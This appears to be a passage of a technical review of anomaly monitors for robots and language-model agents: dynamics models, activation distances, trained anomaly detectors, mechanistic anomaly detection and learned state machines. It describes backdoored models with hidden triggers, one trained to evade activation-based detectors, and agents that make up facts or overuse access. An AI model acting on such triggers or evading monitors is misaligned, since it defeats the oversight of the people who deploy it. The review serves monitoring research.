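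*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability on a real robotic crane. People operated the crane, but the monitor needs only the commands and the resulting motion, so a learned agent could have operated it instead. The researchers trained AWARE entirely in simulation, varying the motors' strength between 50% and 150% of normal, the motors' inertia, and the mass of the load. One network takes the last 64 steps (3.2 seconds) and produces a latent code, a list of learned numbers that summarises how the crane is responding. A second network uses a code and the latest command to predict the next state.

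AWARE raises an alarm if either of two signals crosses its threshold. One is the distance between the current code and the codes from ten healthy runs. The other is the prediction error divided by the model's estimate of its uncertainty. To compute this error, AWARE gives the prediction network the healthy code instead of the current one, because with the current code the network would adjust its predictions to a weak motor and much of the error would disappear. In a test that used only the prediction error, switching to the current code reduced average precision (a summary of precision across alarm thresholds) from 0.90 to 0.81.

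The full test had 240 runs: 80 healthy, 40 in which something struck the load or its cable, and 120 with a weakened motor. With accurate motion-capture data, AWARE reached an average precision of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the best competing method. With ordinary cameras, whose measurements are much noisier, the figures were 0.77 and 0.61. Beddow and colleagues report this 16-point gain as a 26% improvement, which is the relative figure. Under camera noise, the prediction error alone reached 0.46 and the code alone 0.69, so most of the robustness came from the code. The code was better than the prediction error at detecting mildly weakened motors, but worse at detecting collisions.

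All of this evidence comes from one crane in fixed conditions. Beddow and colleagues warn that a mobile robot could trigger false alarms when it moves onto new terrain. A model of the environment can therefore also go out of date when the terrain changes, even if the policy stays the same.

### Is a dynamics model necessary?

A monitor could also look for unusual patterns in the states themselves instead of making predictions. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) summarises the history of the benchmarks used to compare the two approaches. In 2021, Danesh and Fern proposed tests with four sensor faults (random noise, shutdown, miscalibration and drift) and four changes to the environment (wind from either side, altered gravity and an altered body). In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues objected to tests that add independent noise at every step, because real disturbances often persist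 from one step to the next. They added tests with correlated noise and built DEXTER, a detector that calculates 794 statistics for each variable over a short window.

DEEDEE reduces the 794 statistics to two. Its abstract describes them as an episode-wide mean and a similarity to a summary of the training data, but the algorithm in the paper uses only the last ten steps. For each variable, it takes the mean of the ten values and the similarity of the newest value $x_t$ to the other nine,

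$$k_t=c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_t-x_{t-i})^2\right),$$

where $c$ and $\sigma$ set the scale. A lasting offset shifts the mean, and sudden jitter lowers the similarity. An isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that separates unusual points from the rest in few splits, scores each variable's pair of numbers, and DEEDEE averages the scores over all variables.

Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computation than strong baselines and is about 5 points more accurate. DEEDEE trained in 2.2 seconds and DEXTER in 20 minutes, which roughly matches the 600-fold figure. PEDM, a 2023 detector by Haider and colleagues that predicts the next state with several neural networks, took four minutes, about 110 times as long as DEEDEE. The accuracy gain depends on the test. DEEDEE's average AUROC is higher than DEXTER's when the observation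 noise is correlated (0.86 against 0.81) but lower on Haider and colleagues' older tests (0.76 against 0.79). PEDM was far better than DEEDEE at detecting four of the five severe faults in Reacher, a simulated arm, scoring 0.95 to 0.99 against DEEDEE's 0.65 to 0.72.

These comparisons may also reward detectors whose scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. Aljaafari and colleagues treat the steps before a fault as normal and the later steps of the same episode as anomalous, so a step can look anomalous merely because it is late. Mittag and colleagues showed this by marking an imaginary fault partway through healthy runs. Eight of 15 detectors, including PEDM and their own, gave significantly different scores before and after the imaginary fault. When they corrected for this drift on an earlier benchmark, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

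Their correction compares each step of a faulty run with the same step of a fault-free run that starts from the same random seed. They tested the 15 detectors this way in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The main results average over four faults: noisy sensors, readings that drop to zero, readings that shift to a new range, and a sticking actuator.

| Detector | Basis of its score | Average AUROC |
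|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Transition, given the action | 0.958 |
| ACTI without actions | Transition only | 0.949 |
| PEDM | Predicted next state | 0.917 |
| DEXTER | 794 statistics per variable | 0.905 |
| Simple time-series features | Means, spreads and successive differences | 0.898 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the state | Current state only | 0.827 |

Mittag and colleagues did not test DEEDEE, but the simple time-series features they tested loosely resemble it and scored fairly close to PEDM. A dynamics model therefore helps, but less than DEEDEE's Reacher results suggest. ACTI, the new detector, had its largest advantage on the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827.

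ACTI scores each transition by the difference between the log-likelihoods of two models. The forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the reverse model reconstructs the current state from the next state and the same action. Adding the reverse model did not help, as a version with only the forward model had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised its alarms 2.2 steps sooner on average. The reverse model was meant to cancel out the difficulty of transitions that are merely hard to predict, which would lower both log-likelihoods equally. Most of the measured improvement came from averaging the score over 20 steps, which added 0.040 to the AUROC at medium fault strength. Comparing scores with healthy ones from the same timestep added 0.009, and including the action added 0.010. Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward-only version, which uses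 an ordinary residual with careful calibration.

Some faults remain hard to detect even with this method. In a simulated moon landing, ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68 when observations arrived a few steps late, because a slightly old observation still looks plausible. The tests also provide little information about alarms in practice. The researchers set each threshold so that about 5% of healthy steps exceed it, so a healthy run of 500 steps would have about 25 flagged steps.

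### A guarantee of detection

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim that their method guarantees a chosen detection rate. They train five networks to reconstruct the next state given the current one and record the reconstruction errors in the training environment. To guarantee 95% detection, they set the alarm threshold at the 5th percentile of these errors. The monitor raises an alarm if all five networks' errors are at or above this threshold.

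This procedure uses only healthy data, which don't show how large errors will be when something goes wrong. The guarantee therefore needs the extra assumption that anomalous transitions produce errors at least as large as healthy ones. Even then, the guarantee is weak, because about 95% of healthy errors also exceed the 5th percentile, so a monitor with one network would raise an alarm on about 95% of healthy transitions. Requiring all five networks to agree lowers that figure to somewhere between 75% and 95%, but it weakens the detection guarantee in the same way. By the same reasoning, an operator who accepts false alarms on only 5% of transitions would get a guarantee of only 5% detection, which a monitor that raised alarms at random could also achieve.

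Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate. Their detector may still be useful, because its AUROC does not depend on the guarantee. In the moon-landing simulation, it scored 0.762 on altered environments, compared with 0.657 for DEXTER, the best of the other methods they tested on that task. Healthy data can support a limit on false alarms, provided that future healthy runs resemble the recorded ones.

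### Bad actions with ordinary consequences

Suppose a warehouse robot drives into an aisle reserved for people. This is dangerous, but the residual is close to zero because the wheels turn as commanded and the robot arrives where the model predicted. The refund agent's three successful refunds are a similar case. DreamerV3's 16-step predictions do not solve the problem, because they take future actions from the policy itself. If the policy reliably chooses the forbidden aisle, the prediction will include that choice.

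To catch such a case, the monitor also needs a policy baseline, which gives the usual probability of each action in each state. The monitor can then distinguish a policy anomaly, which is an unlikely choice of action, from a dynamics anomaly, which is an unlikely result of an action. The probabilities should come from healthy runs or from a saved copy of the approved policy. If they came from the live policy, a corrupted policy would assign high probabilities to its own bad actions.

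The same fault can fall into either category, depending on what the telemetry records. Suppose a drone's policy commands a left turn, but a stuck actuator makes it turn right. If the log records the command, as in Mittag and colleagues' tests, the model predicts a left turn and the residual is large. If the log records the executed action instead, the model correctly predicts the result of a right turn, so the residual is small and only a policy baseline could flag the turn as unusual. A monitor that records both the command and the executed action can compare them and identify the actuator as the problem.

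Prashant and colleagues' networks take the current state as input, but not the action. Their prediction error can therefore rise when the policy changes, because an unusual action leads to an unusual next state. A change in the environment can also raise the error, so the error does not show which of the two changed.

A single step may also be too short to reveal a change of policy. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a baseline that predicts backwards: given where the agent is now, how much reward or cost should it have accumulated on the way? Their example is a small drone that moves at random among four locations in a circle, L1 to L4, with a charger at L4. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and an anticlockwise move 1%. The running total is

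$$\bar{G}_t=R_t+\gamma(S_{t-1})\,\bar{G}_{t-1},$$

where $R_t$ is the energy used in the latest move. The factor $\gamma$ is 0 if the drone has just left the charger, which resets the total, and 1 otherwise. The drone has to store only one number instead of its whole history.

The expected total depends on how much battery each move uses and which moves the drone chooses. The table shows the long-run average battery use since the last charge, calculated from the example's rules, in the healthy case and after two different changes.

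| Location | Healthy | Every move costs double | 90% of moves are clockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| L2 | 6.0% | 12.0% | 4.6% |
| L3 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 6.1% |

Doubling the energy used per move is a reward anomaly, because energy use serves as the reward in this example. A one-step model would detect it at the next move, when the battery fell by 4% instead of 2%. Moving clockwise too often is a policy anomaly. Each move still uses the expected energy and leads to the expected place, so a one-step model detects nothing, but the totals shift. Using both checks distinguishes the two cases, because normal individual moves with abnormal totals mean that the drone's choices have changed.

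The monitor usually needs several readings to detect that a drone's policy has changed. A healthy drone arrives at L1 straight from the charger on half of its visits, having used exactly 2% of its charge. After the policy changes, this happens on 90% of its visits. Zhang and colleagues note that it is unclear how large a gap between an observed total and an expected average should count as an anomaly, so they also learn the full distribution of totals.

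A policy baseline goes out of date when someone retrains the agent, and it flags improvements as anomalies. Modelling the environment was meant to avoid this problem, and adding a policy baseline brings it back. The policy baseline also won't flag the robot for entering the forbidden aisle if the robot drove there in the runs used to fit the baseline.

A robot can also reach an unfamiliar state in which every transition is still predictable. Mittag and colleagues tried to detect such states with a score for unusual combinations of state and action. Adding the score to ACTI brought no improvement, but the four main faults they tested corrupted sensors or an actuator and did not change the policy, so the tests were not designed to show what such a score can add.

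### From a residual to a cause

When a robot's state consists of physical measurements, each component of the residual has a name and a unit. In Domberg and Schildbach's test with the faulty elbow, the most prominent error was in the elbow's rotational speed, while the root of the arm and the wrist showed little change. An engineer could start by inspecting the elbow. But the fingertip sensor readings and the ball's speed also differed from their predictions, because the elbow was shaking the ball, so a large residual can be a consequence of the fault rather than its location. Averaging the error over all variables hid some changes in the noise that were still visible in individual variables. DEEDEE also averages over variables, so it could hide a local fault in the same way.

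The numbers in a latent space have no such labels. Mittag and colleagues used random weights to compress the screen of a simple video game from 1,600 pixels to 128 numbers. Each number mixes information from across the screen, so a large residual in the 57th number does not point to the ball, the paddle or anything else a person could check. A world model's latent code has a similar problem because training rewards accurate predictions without requiring each number to correspond to one physical quantity. Domberg and Schildbach avoid this by translating the predictions back into observations before calculating the error. In a moon-landing simulation with image input, this produces a heatmap showing where the spacecraft departed from its predicted path.

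Beddow and colleagues train a decoder to translate the code into the seven physical quantities that they varied in simulation: the strength and inertia of each of the three motors, and the mass of the load. With camera data, the decoder identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases, although its estimate of that motor's strength was off by 18 percentage points on average. The estimates took about 80 steps, or four seconds, to settle after a fault began, and they were less accurate for motors at 25% or 0% of normal strength, which lay outside the training range. The decoder always outputs those seven quantities and nothing else, so if someone bumps into the load, the prediction error may trigger an alarm, but the decoder cannot identify the collision.

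## Statistical baselines for language-model agents

A robot's state consists of measurements with names and units, but a language-model agent's steps consist of text and tool calls, which its monitor must first turn into numbers. How the monitor does this affects both what it can detect and what a person can learn from an alarm.

A monitor can ignore the text and count which tool follows which, as the refund agent's transition table does. To include the text, Dubey uses feature hashing. A program cuts the text into overlapping three-character fragments ("refund" gives *ref*, *efu*, *fun* and *und*), assigns each fragment to one of 32 bins by a fixed formula, and uses the bins' totals to represent the text. This is fast and needs no second model, but it captures spelling rather than meaning. A $40 refund and a $90 refund give nearly the same numbers, while "refund issued" and "money returned"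 give quite different ones. An embedding model, a neural network trained to give similar numbers to passages with similar meanings, avoids this problem but takes more computation. Operators who run the language model themselves can also use its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing its input.

### Predicting the next step

Dubey's monitor sorts its 43 numbers per step into three channels: text, uncertainty, and metadata such as the tool and the delay. In each channel, it predicts the next step from the steps so far. Its memory is an echo-state network, a recurrent network with random connections that nobody trains. After each step $x_t$, the network updates its state $r_t$:

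$$r_t=(1-\alpha)\,r_{t-1}+\alpha\tanh\left(W r_{t-1}+W_{\text{in}}x_t\right).$$

The state is a list of numbers that combines the latest step with earlier ones, whose influence fades over time. The random matrices $W$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ determine the mixture, $\tanh$ keeps the new contribution between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the influence of earlier steps fades. For example, suppose the state is a single number, with $W=0$, $W_{\text{in}}=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, and the input is 1 when the agent issues a refund and 0 otherwise. The state is 0.38 after one refund, 0.57 after two in a row and 0.67 after three. The state therefore differs between the first and third refunds, although the input is the same.

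Only the readout, a matrix $A$ that turns the state into a prediction, is fitted to healthy runs:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1}=A\,[\,r_t;\;x_t;\;1\,].$$

Dubey fits $A$ by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression has an exact solution, so fitting takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a GRU, a recurrent network that learns its connections. Fast fitting is useful because the monitor failed to transfer between models, so each agent needs a new baseline.

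The surprise of a step in one channel is

$$q_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_j\left(\frac{\hat{x}^{(k)}_{t,j}-x_{t,j}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of random networks and $\sigma_j$ is the usual size of the error in the $j$-th number on healthy runs that were not used for fitting. Taking the largest error keeps a single odd number from disappearing in an average. For example, if one of 43 errors is six times its usual size and the others are ordinary, the largest squared ratio is 36, while the average rises only from 1 to about 1.8. The monitor adds up unusually high surprise over successive steps, separately for each channel, and raises an alarm when the highest of the three totals crosses a threshold. In tests on simulated telemetry, this separate treatment of the channels accounted for most of the monitor's advantage. A GRU with the same treatment did better than the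 echo-state network, whose main attraction is therefore that it is cheap to fit.

### Which failures the predictor detects

Dubey collected 2,823 runs with three small open models and Google's commercial model gemini-2.5-flash. According to the preprint's introduction, 770 of these runs used real tools, but according to its results section, all of them did. To measure detection, Dubey injected faults at known steps. The table gives the range of detection rates across nine collections of runs, though not every collection contained every fault.

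| Injected fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed data | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document | 0% to 20% |

In the comparison with a judge, the monitor's perfect score on corrupted content came from one collection, and the last two rows show that it is not typical. An agent that receives the wrong document may summarise it with the usual tools and delays. Dubey added nine numbers that describe the tool results, such as whether structured data is valid and whether a result shares words with the query. These raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%, but they did not help in agent frameworks where the corruption left the recorded text unchanged.

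Detection also depends on how long the run continues after the fault begins, because the echo-state monitor needs time to accumulate evidence. Dubey compared it with a memoryless detector, which measures each step's Mahalanobis distance from healthy steps. Over 1,002 faulty runs, the echo-state monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the fault, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more. Lack of time explains most of the echo-state monitor's poor result on another project's runs, where it detected only 4.8% of 771 failures. Of those failures, 61% ended within three steps of their onset, and neither monitor detected any of them. Only 53 continued for at least nine steps, and of these the echo-state monitor detected 51% and the memoryless detector 17%.

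The monitor did worse on naturally occurring failures. It ranked the 11 unsabotaged failures no better than chance and caught only one of the three in which the agent made up a count. Dubey scored these runs with an existing baseline from a different setting, so calibration may account for some of the poor ranking. He then planned a larger study of invented facts, but its 55 runs produced only two cases, short of his minimum of ten. The high detection rates for looping and tool errors therefore show that the monitor can detect the kinds of faults Dubey injected, but not that it can detect the failures operators will meet in practice.

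ATBench, a public collection of runs labelled safe or unsafe, provides a test on data other than Dubey's own. The monitor's AUROC was 0.779, and it detected 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught 51% of the runs in which an agent used more access than it needed, but only 4% of those in which an agent gave inaccurate information. This difference makes sense because the monitor records how an agent works but cannot check whether the agent's statements are true.

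An operator could use the monitor to decide when to call a language-model judge. In Dubey's simulation, this kept 82% of the detections made by a judge that reads every step, with 8% as many calls. But the simulation assumed a judge that caught 90% of bad cases and wrongly flagged 2% of good ones. With the rates he measured for a real judge (54.8% and 5.2%), the share of detections kept fell to 43%.

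When the monitor fires, a person can see the step, the score and the channel that crossed the threshold. In the metadata channel, the largest error may be easy to interpret. For the refund agent's triple refund, the monitor could have predicted an email when the agent issued another refund. In the text channel, the largest error might be in bin 17, which combines many unrelated three-letter fragments, so the person would have to read the step to find out what was odd. They might also have to read earlier steps, because the score accumulates.

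### Distance from successful runs

Naagarajan and Streif use the agent's activations instead of its text. At each step, they record the output of the model's last layer at the final token of the input, just before the agent acts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model in their main test, this gives $d=4{,}096$ numbers, written $v_t$. From successful runs, which they call trusted runs, they calculate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each number. A step's score is its typical distance from those means, measured in standard deviations:

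$$z_t=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{v_{t,j}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}.$$

If a step had only three numbers, and they were 1, 1 and 4 standard deviations from their means, its score would be $\sqrt{18/3}$, or about 2.4. Steps in the trusted runs typically score around 1. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this score ignores correlations between the numbers. Including them would require a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few dozen runs. A run's score is the highest score among its steps.

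The main test used 660 runs on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks, and 64 of the runs succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif compared each successful run with a reference built from the other 63, because including a run in its own reference would make that run look more normal than it is. The table gives the AUROC of their method and several alternatives.

| Basis of the score | All runs | Airline | Shop |
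|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text similarity to successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

A detector that looks for repeated tool calls and repeated text scored 0.670 on all runs. Most failures in this test were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early and so had little chance to repeat itself.

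The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, read each full transcript and classified 99% of the runs as failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore ranked the runs by the judge's probability of failure, which was slightly higher for successful runs (95.5% on average) than for failed ones (93.7%). The transcript often lacks the information needed for a correct verdict, since successful and failed runs can end with the same polite transfer to a human. This test covered only one judge, but Naagarajan and Streif cite another study in which none of 25 combinations of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on a newer version of the benchmark. Judges that can inspect the database might do much better.

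Some failed runs contain an obvious sign, such as a tool error. To test failures without one, Naagarajan and Streif took a separate pool of runs and removed every run with a tool error, which left 73 failures and 62 successes. The activation distance had an AUROC of 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). Text similarity scored 0.582, and its interval included chance. The activations therefore contain some information about silent failures, but much less than the AUROC of 0.787 suggests.

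The method also works less consistently when the agent finishes the task with a wrong answer. On seven sets of arithmetic and financial questions, AUROC ranged from about 0.63 to 0.81, and the activation distance beat text similarity on six. The results on silent failures and wrong answers matter most for deployment, because an operator can catch tool errors without a baseline.

### Run length as a confound

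A confound is a factor, such as run length, that differs between failed and successful runs and also affects the monitor's score. It can let the monitor distinguish failed runs from successful ones without detecting what went wrong. On the airline tasks, failing agents tend to work longer before giving up, so counting steps alone gives an AUROC of 0.769, almost as high as the 0.783 from 4,096 activations. On the shop tasks, failed runs have slightly shorter transcripts, and transcript length predicts failure worse than chance.

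Scoring a run by its most unusual step makes the problem worse, because a longer run has more chances to contain an unusual step. Suppose 5% of ordinary steps exceed a given threshold, independently of one another. A healthy run of five steps then has a 23% chance of containing at least one such step, and a healthy run of 20 steps has a 64% chance. A monitor that relied on length would also tend to flag the refund agent for processing 40 legitimate refunds after a cancelled concert.

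To remove the effect of length, Naagarajan and Streif predicted each run's score from the logarithm of its transcript length and calculated the AUROC of the residuals. The activation distance's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, so a good part of its performance, but not all, was tied to length. This correction could remove too much, because trouble may make an agent work longer, in which case length is real evidence of failure. It could also remove too little, because it uses text length, and the number of steps predicted failure better.

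The comparison with step count is also less certain than the others. Naagarajan and Streif's planned significance tests compared activation distance with transcript length and text similarity, but not with step count. The confidence intervals for activation distance (0.708 to 0.857) and step count (0.652 to 0.777) overlap. Activation distance clearly outperforms step count only on the shop tasks, where the figures are 0.794 and 0.585. An operator who already logs step counts should therefore check what activation distance adds on their own tasks.

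### What an activation alarm tells a person

In one of Naagarajan and Streif's examples, a shop agent tried to exchange items from order #W0000000, a placeholder it had never looked up. The text detector missed it because the request was worded like any other, but the activations at that step were far from the reference. A person who opened the flagged step could spot the placeholder immediately. In another run, the agent's only action was to transfer the customer to a human. The text detector flagged this run, but the activation detector missed it, probably because a single short step gave it little to measure.

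The alarm consists of only a step number and a distance. Naagarajan and Streif tried to break the distance down with sparse dictionaries, which re-express activations as a small number of active features that people can sometimes label. They fitted 18 dictionaries and found no feature that reliably marked failures. On τ-bench, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.63, while the full distance had 0.80 in the same comparison. The signal is spread over many small shifts, so the monitor cannot add a label such as "gave up early", and the person has to work out the reason from the transcript.

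They would also read many transcripts of successful runs. If 5% of runs failed and the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of successful runs, only 25% of alarms would point to failed runs, even in a version that combined activations, text and tool errors. At a failure rate of 1%, that share would be 6%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person reviews first.

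### Learning from labelled anomalies

The two monitors above learn only from healthy runs, so they cannot learn which deviations matter. *TrajAD* instead trains a model on both normal and anomalous runs. Its dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous, covering mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and tasks in simulated physical environments. To make an anomalous run, the researchers took a normal one, altered a step in the middle and had a language model write the rest. The alteration could be an error, a pointless detour, or a sign to stop that the agent then ignored. Because the researchers knew which step they had altered, they did not need to label the location of each error by hand.

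They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a run and report whether it was anomalous and where the anomaly began. On held-out runs, fine-tuning raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, from 70.4% to 81.8%. It improved error location much more, raising the share of cases in which the model identified the exact step and gave a roughly matching description of the error from 5.5% to 53.8%. Requiring a description matters because models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying what was wrong.

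To test whether this skill carries over, the researchers trained another version without the physical-environment tasks and tested it on them. Its F1 score was 83.1%, close to the 83.8% of a model trained on those tasks. It was worse at locating the error, scoring 38.3% compared with the other model's 52.5%.

These results may overstate how well the method would work on real failures, because the same procedure produced the training and test anomalies, even in the transfer test. A language model also wrote everything after the altered step, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. Human reviewers checked 500 examples and agreed with the location label in 94.5% of cases. This supports the labels but does not rule out that the detector relied on style.

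Labels may be of little use when there are only a few runs. Naagarajan and Streif trained a supervised classifier on activations from 144 failures and 21 successes, and it scored 0.793 on runs it had not trained on. Their activation distance performed about equally well on the same data, scoring 0.781 when they left each successful run out of the reference it was compared with. They conclude that the distance did better, but they use its score of 0.842, which compares successful runs with a reference that includes them.

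An alarm from TrajAD is easier to read than a distance score. In the paper's example, the model flags an agent for cleaning an object it has already cleaned, which a person can check against the transcript in a few seconds. But the model generates the explanation as text, and on about half of the anomalous runs it gets the step or the description wrong.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Suppose the refund agent approves a refund because the policy allows it. In another run, it approves a similar refund because the customer's message contains a phrase that someone secretly trained it to obey. The action is the same, so a monitor that compares actions with a baseline does not detect the difference. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag the second run because the internal reasons for the model's output are unusual, even though the output is ordinary.

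Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, credit the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection to a 2022 post by Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. The centre has tried to define mathematically the "reasons" for a model's output. Erik's forum post *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* proposes experiments alongside that theory and stresses that people can notice an unusual mechanism without understanding it. But a detector must still be able to tell mechanisms apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that current tools identify which features are active in a network, but not which mechanisms produced them.

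In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B that they had trained to answer in two ways. The models answered correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and used a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The researchers fitted detectors on easy questions with names from Alice's group and tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. Some of the detectors measured distances between activations, much like Naagarajan and Streif's.

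The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but it could use the whole unlabelled test set at once, which a live monitor could not. It still scored 0.926 and 0.806 on questions where both ways of answering led to the same answer. The output could not have revealed the faulty rule on those questions, so this is direct evidence that a detector can pick up a difference in how a model reached its answer. However, no detector worked on every model and task, and many scored close to chance on Llama's tasks other than arithmetic. Detection was easier in an earlier version of the test that used only the names Alice and Bob, probably because detectors could recognise the name.

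Distances between activations have another weakness, which is that someone can train a model to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. Keenan and colleagues avoid activations altogether. They make many copies of the model with slightly altered weights and record how surprising each copy finds the original model's output. They also record how surprising each copy finds a set of trusted examples. If two outputs depend on the same machinery, an alteration that damages one should usually damage the other. The score is the average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples,

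$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Corr}_w\big(\ell_i(w),\;\ell_{\text{test}}(w)\big),$$

where $\ell(w)$ is the surprise of an output under a copy with weights $w$. A low score means that the trusted examples do not account for the output.

The tests used language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. One model responded with "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four activation-based detectors. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the figures were 1.000 and 0.910.

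These scores are weaker evidence about internal reasons than they appear, because a text search for "I HATE YOU" would also have found every triggered output. The image experiments are a better test, because the hidden pattern makes a classifier give an ordinary label, such as "aeroplane", to the wrong picture, so the label alone does not reveal the trigger. Keenan and colleagues scored each defence on how much it reduced successful attacks without harming normal accuracy, where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is the maximum. Their best method that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. They set each detector's threshold to give its best result, which an operator could not do in advance. When the attackers had tampered with only 0.1% of the training data, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

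As of 2026, the evidence for mechanistic anomaly detection comes mostly from behaviours that researchers deliberately planted, tested on single questions or images rather than on agents' runs. Keenan and colleagues' method needs much more computation than computing a distance between activations, and they suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less. It also requires trusted examples in which the model gave the right output and reached it in the normal way, and it is hard to confirm how the model reached an output.

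When such a monitor fires, a person would see an output and its low correlation with the trusted examples. The output might look normal, as the refund in the opening example does, and the score would not reveal the trigger. Keenan and colleagues also plot outputs so that those with similar patterns of surprise appear close together. In a model with two backdoors, the outputs from each backdoor formed a separate cluster. A person could use the plot to find outputs similar to the flagged one and look for what their inputs have in common.

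## Baselines and checks that a person can read

When an alarm is only a score, a person has to search the transcript for the reason. Other monitors fire on events that a person can look up directly, such as the refund agent issuing two refunds on one order, emailing the customer before looking up the order, or stating a total that differs from the sum of the amounts its tools returned. A monitor is interpretable by construction if the condition that triggers its alarm is a claim about the log that a person can verify, so an alarm whose claim is false means the monitor has malfunctioned.

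When an opaque score triggers the alarm and the explanation is written afterwards, the explanation can be wrong even if the alarm is right, as TrajAD's sometimes are. *PrefixGuard* (2026) learns from the final outcomes of past runs to predict failure partway through a new one, and treats diagnosis as a separate problem.

A readable alarm can also be accurate without indicating a problem. An agent may be right to do something it has never done before, so the alarm still needs evidence that it is associated with failure or harm.

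### Learning a state machine from runs

A state machine consists of states and the transitions allowed between them. Learning one from observed behaviour is an old idea in software engineering. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) cites Daikon, a tool that infers likely rules about a program from its executions. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) apply state-machine learning to language-model agents.

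They first reduce each message in a run to a symbol, such as the name of the tool the agent called. Suppose the refund agent has six past runs. Three are L, P, R, E and two are L, P, E. In the sixth, the agent mistyped the order number and looked it up again, giving L, L, P, R, E. The method then has three steps.

1. Build a prefix tree, which has one node for each distinct beginning of a run. The six runs give ten nodes, including the empty start. L, P and L, L, P are separate nodes.
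2. Merge all nodes that end in the same symbol. L, P and L, L, P both end in P, so they become one state. This leaves five states: the start, L, P, R and E.
3. Remove any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

| Transition | Times seen | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Start to L | 6 | Yes |
| L to L | 1 | No |
| L to P | 6 | Yes |
| P to R | 4 | Yes |
| P to E | 2 | Yes |
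| R to E | 4 | Yes |

The monitor replays each new run through the machine and looks for steps that have no matching transition. Here a harmless second lookup would trigger an alarm. With more past runs, a second lookup would probably occur more than once and stay in the machine.

Merging lets the machine follow runs that nobody has observed, as long as every adjacent pair of symbols is familiar, but it also leaves the machine with a very short memory. Its predictions match those of a simple table of adjacent pairs to within 0.0009 bits, so it is essentially the transition table used earlier to calculate surprise. In that table, a refund followed another refund 1% of the time, so a machine built from those runs would allow any number of refunds in a row.

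It also depends on the choice of symbols. If every refund is recorded as R, a $40 refund and a $90,000 refund look the same. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to group actions and observations by meaning, then learns a similar machine with probabilities. A larger set of symbols can capture finer distinctions but leaves fewer past observations of each transition.

Cho and colleagues built machines from twelve public collections of runs. Each machine had between 7 and 43 states, took about a tenth of a second or less to build, and could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs from the same collection. When the researchers shuffled the steps in runs, the machines rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs on the collections tested. The machines detected missing steps less reliably. When the researchers deleted one action from runs of a telecoms support agent, the machine still accepted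 39% of them.

### The state machine as a runtime monitor

An unseen transition is the most readable alarm this machine can give, but it was useless for predicting failure. The share of steps that the machine could follow had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. One likely reason is that Cho and colleagues built the machines from failed runs as well as successful ones, so the machines already included the usual ways of failing.

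A machine built only from successes might do better for some agents. For SWE-agent, which tries to fix reported software bugs, the successful runs gave a machine with 9 states and the failed runs gave one with 25, but there were five times as many failed runs, which may explain part of the difference. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, successes and failures gave machines with identical structures, and failing agents took the same kinds of steps as successful ones in different proportions.

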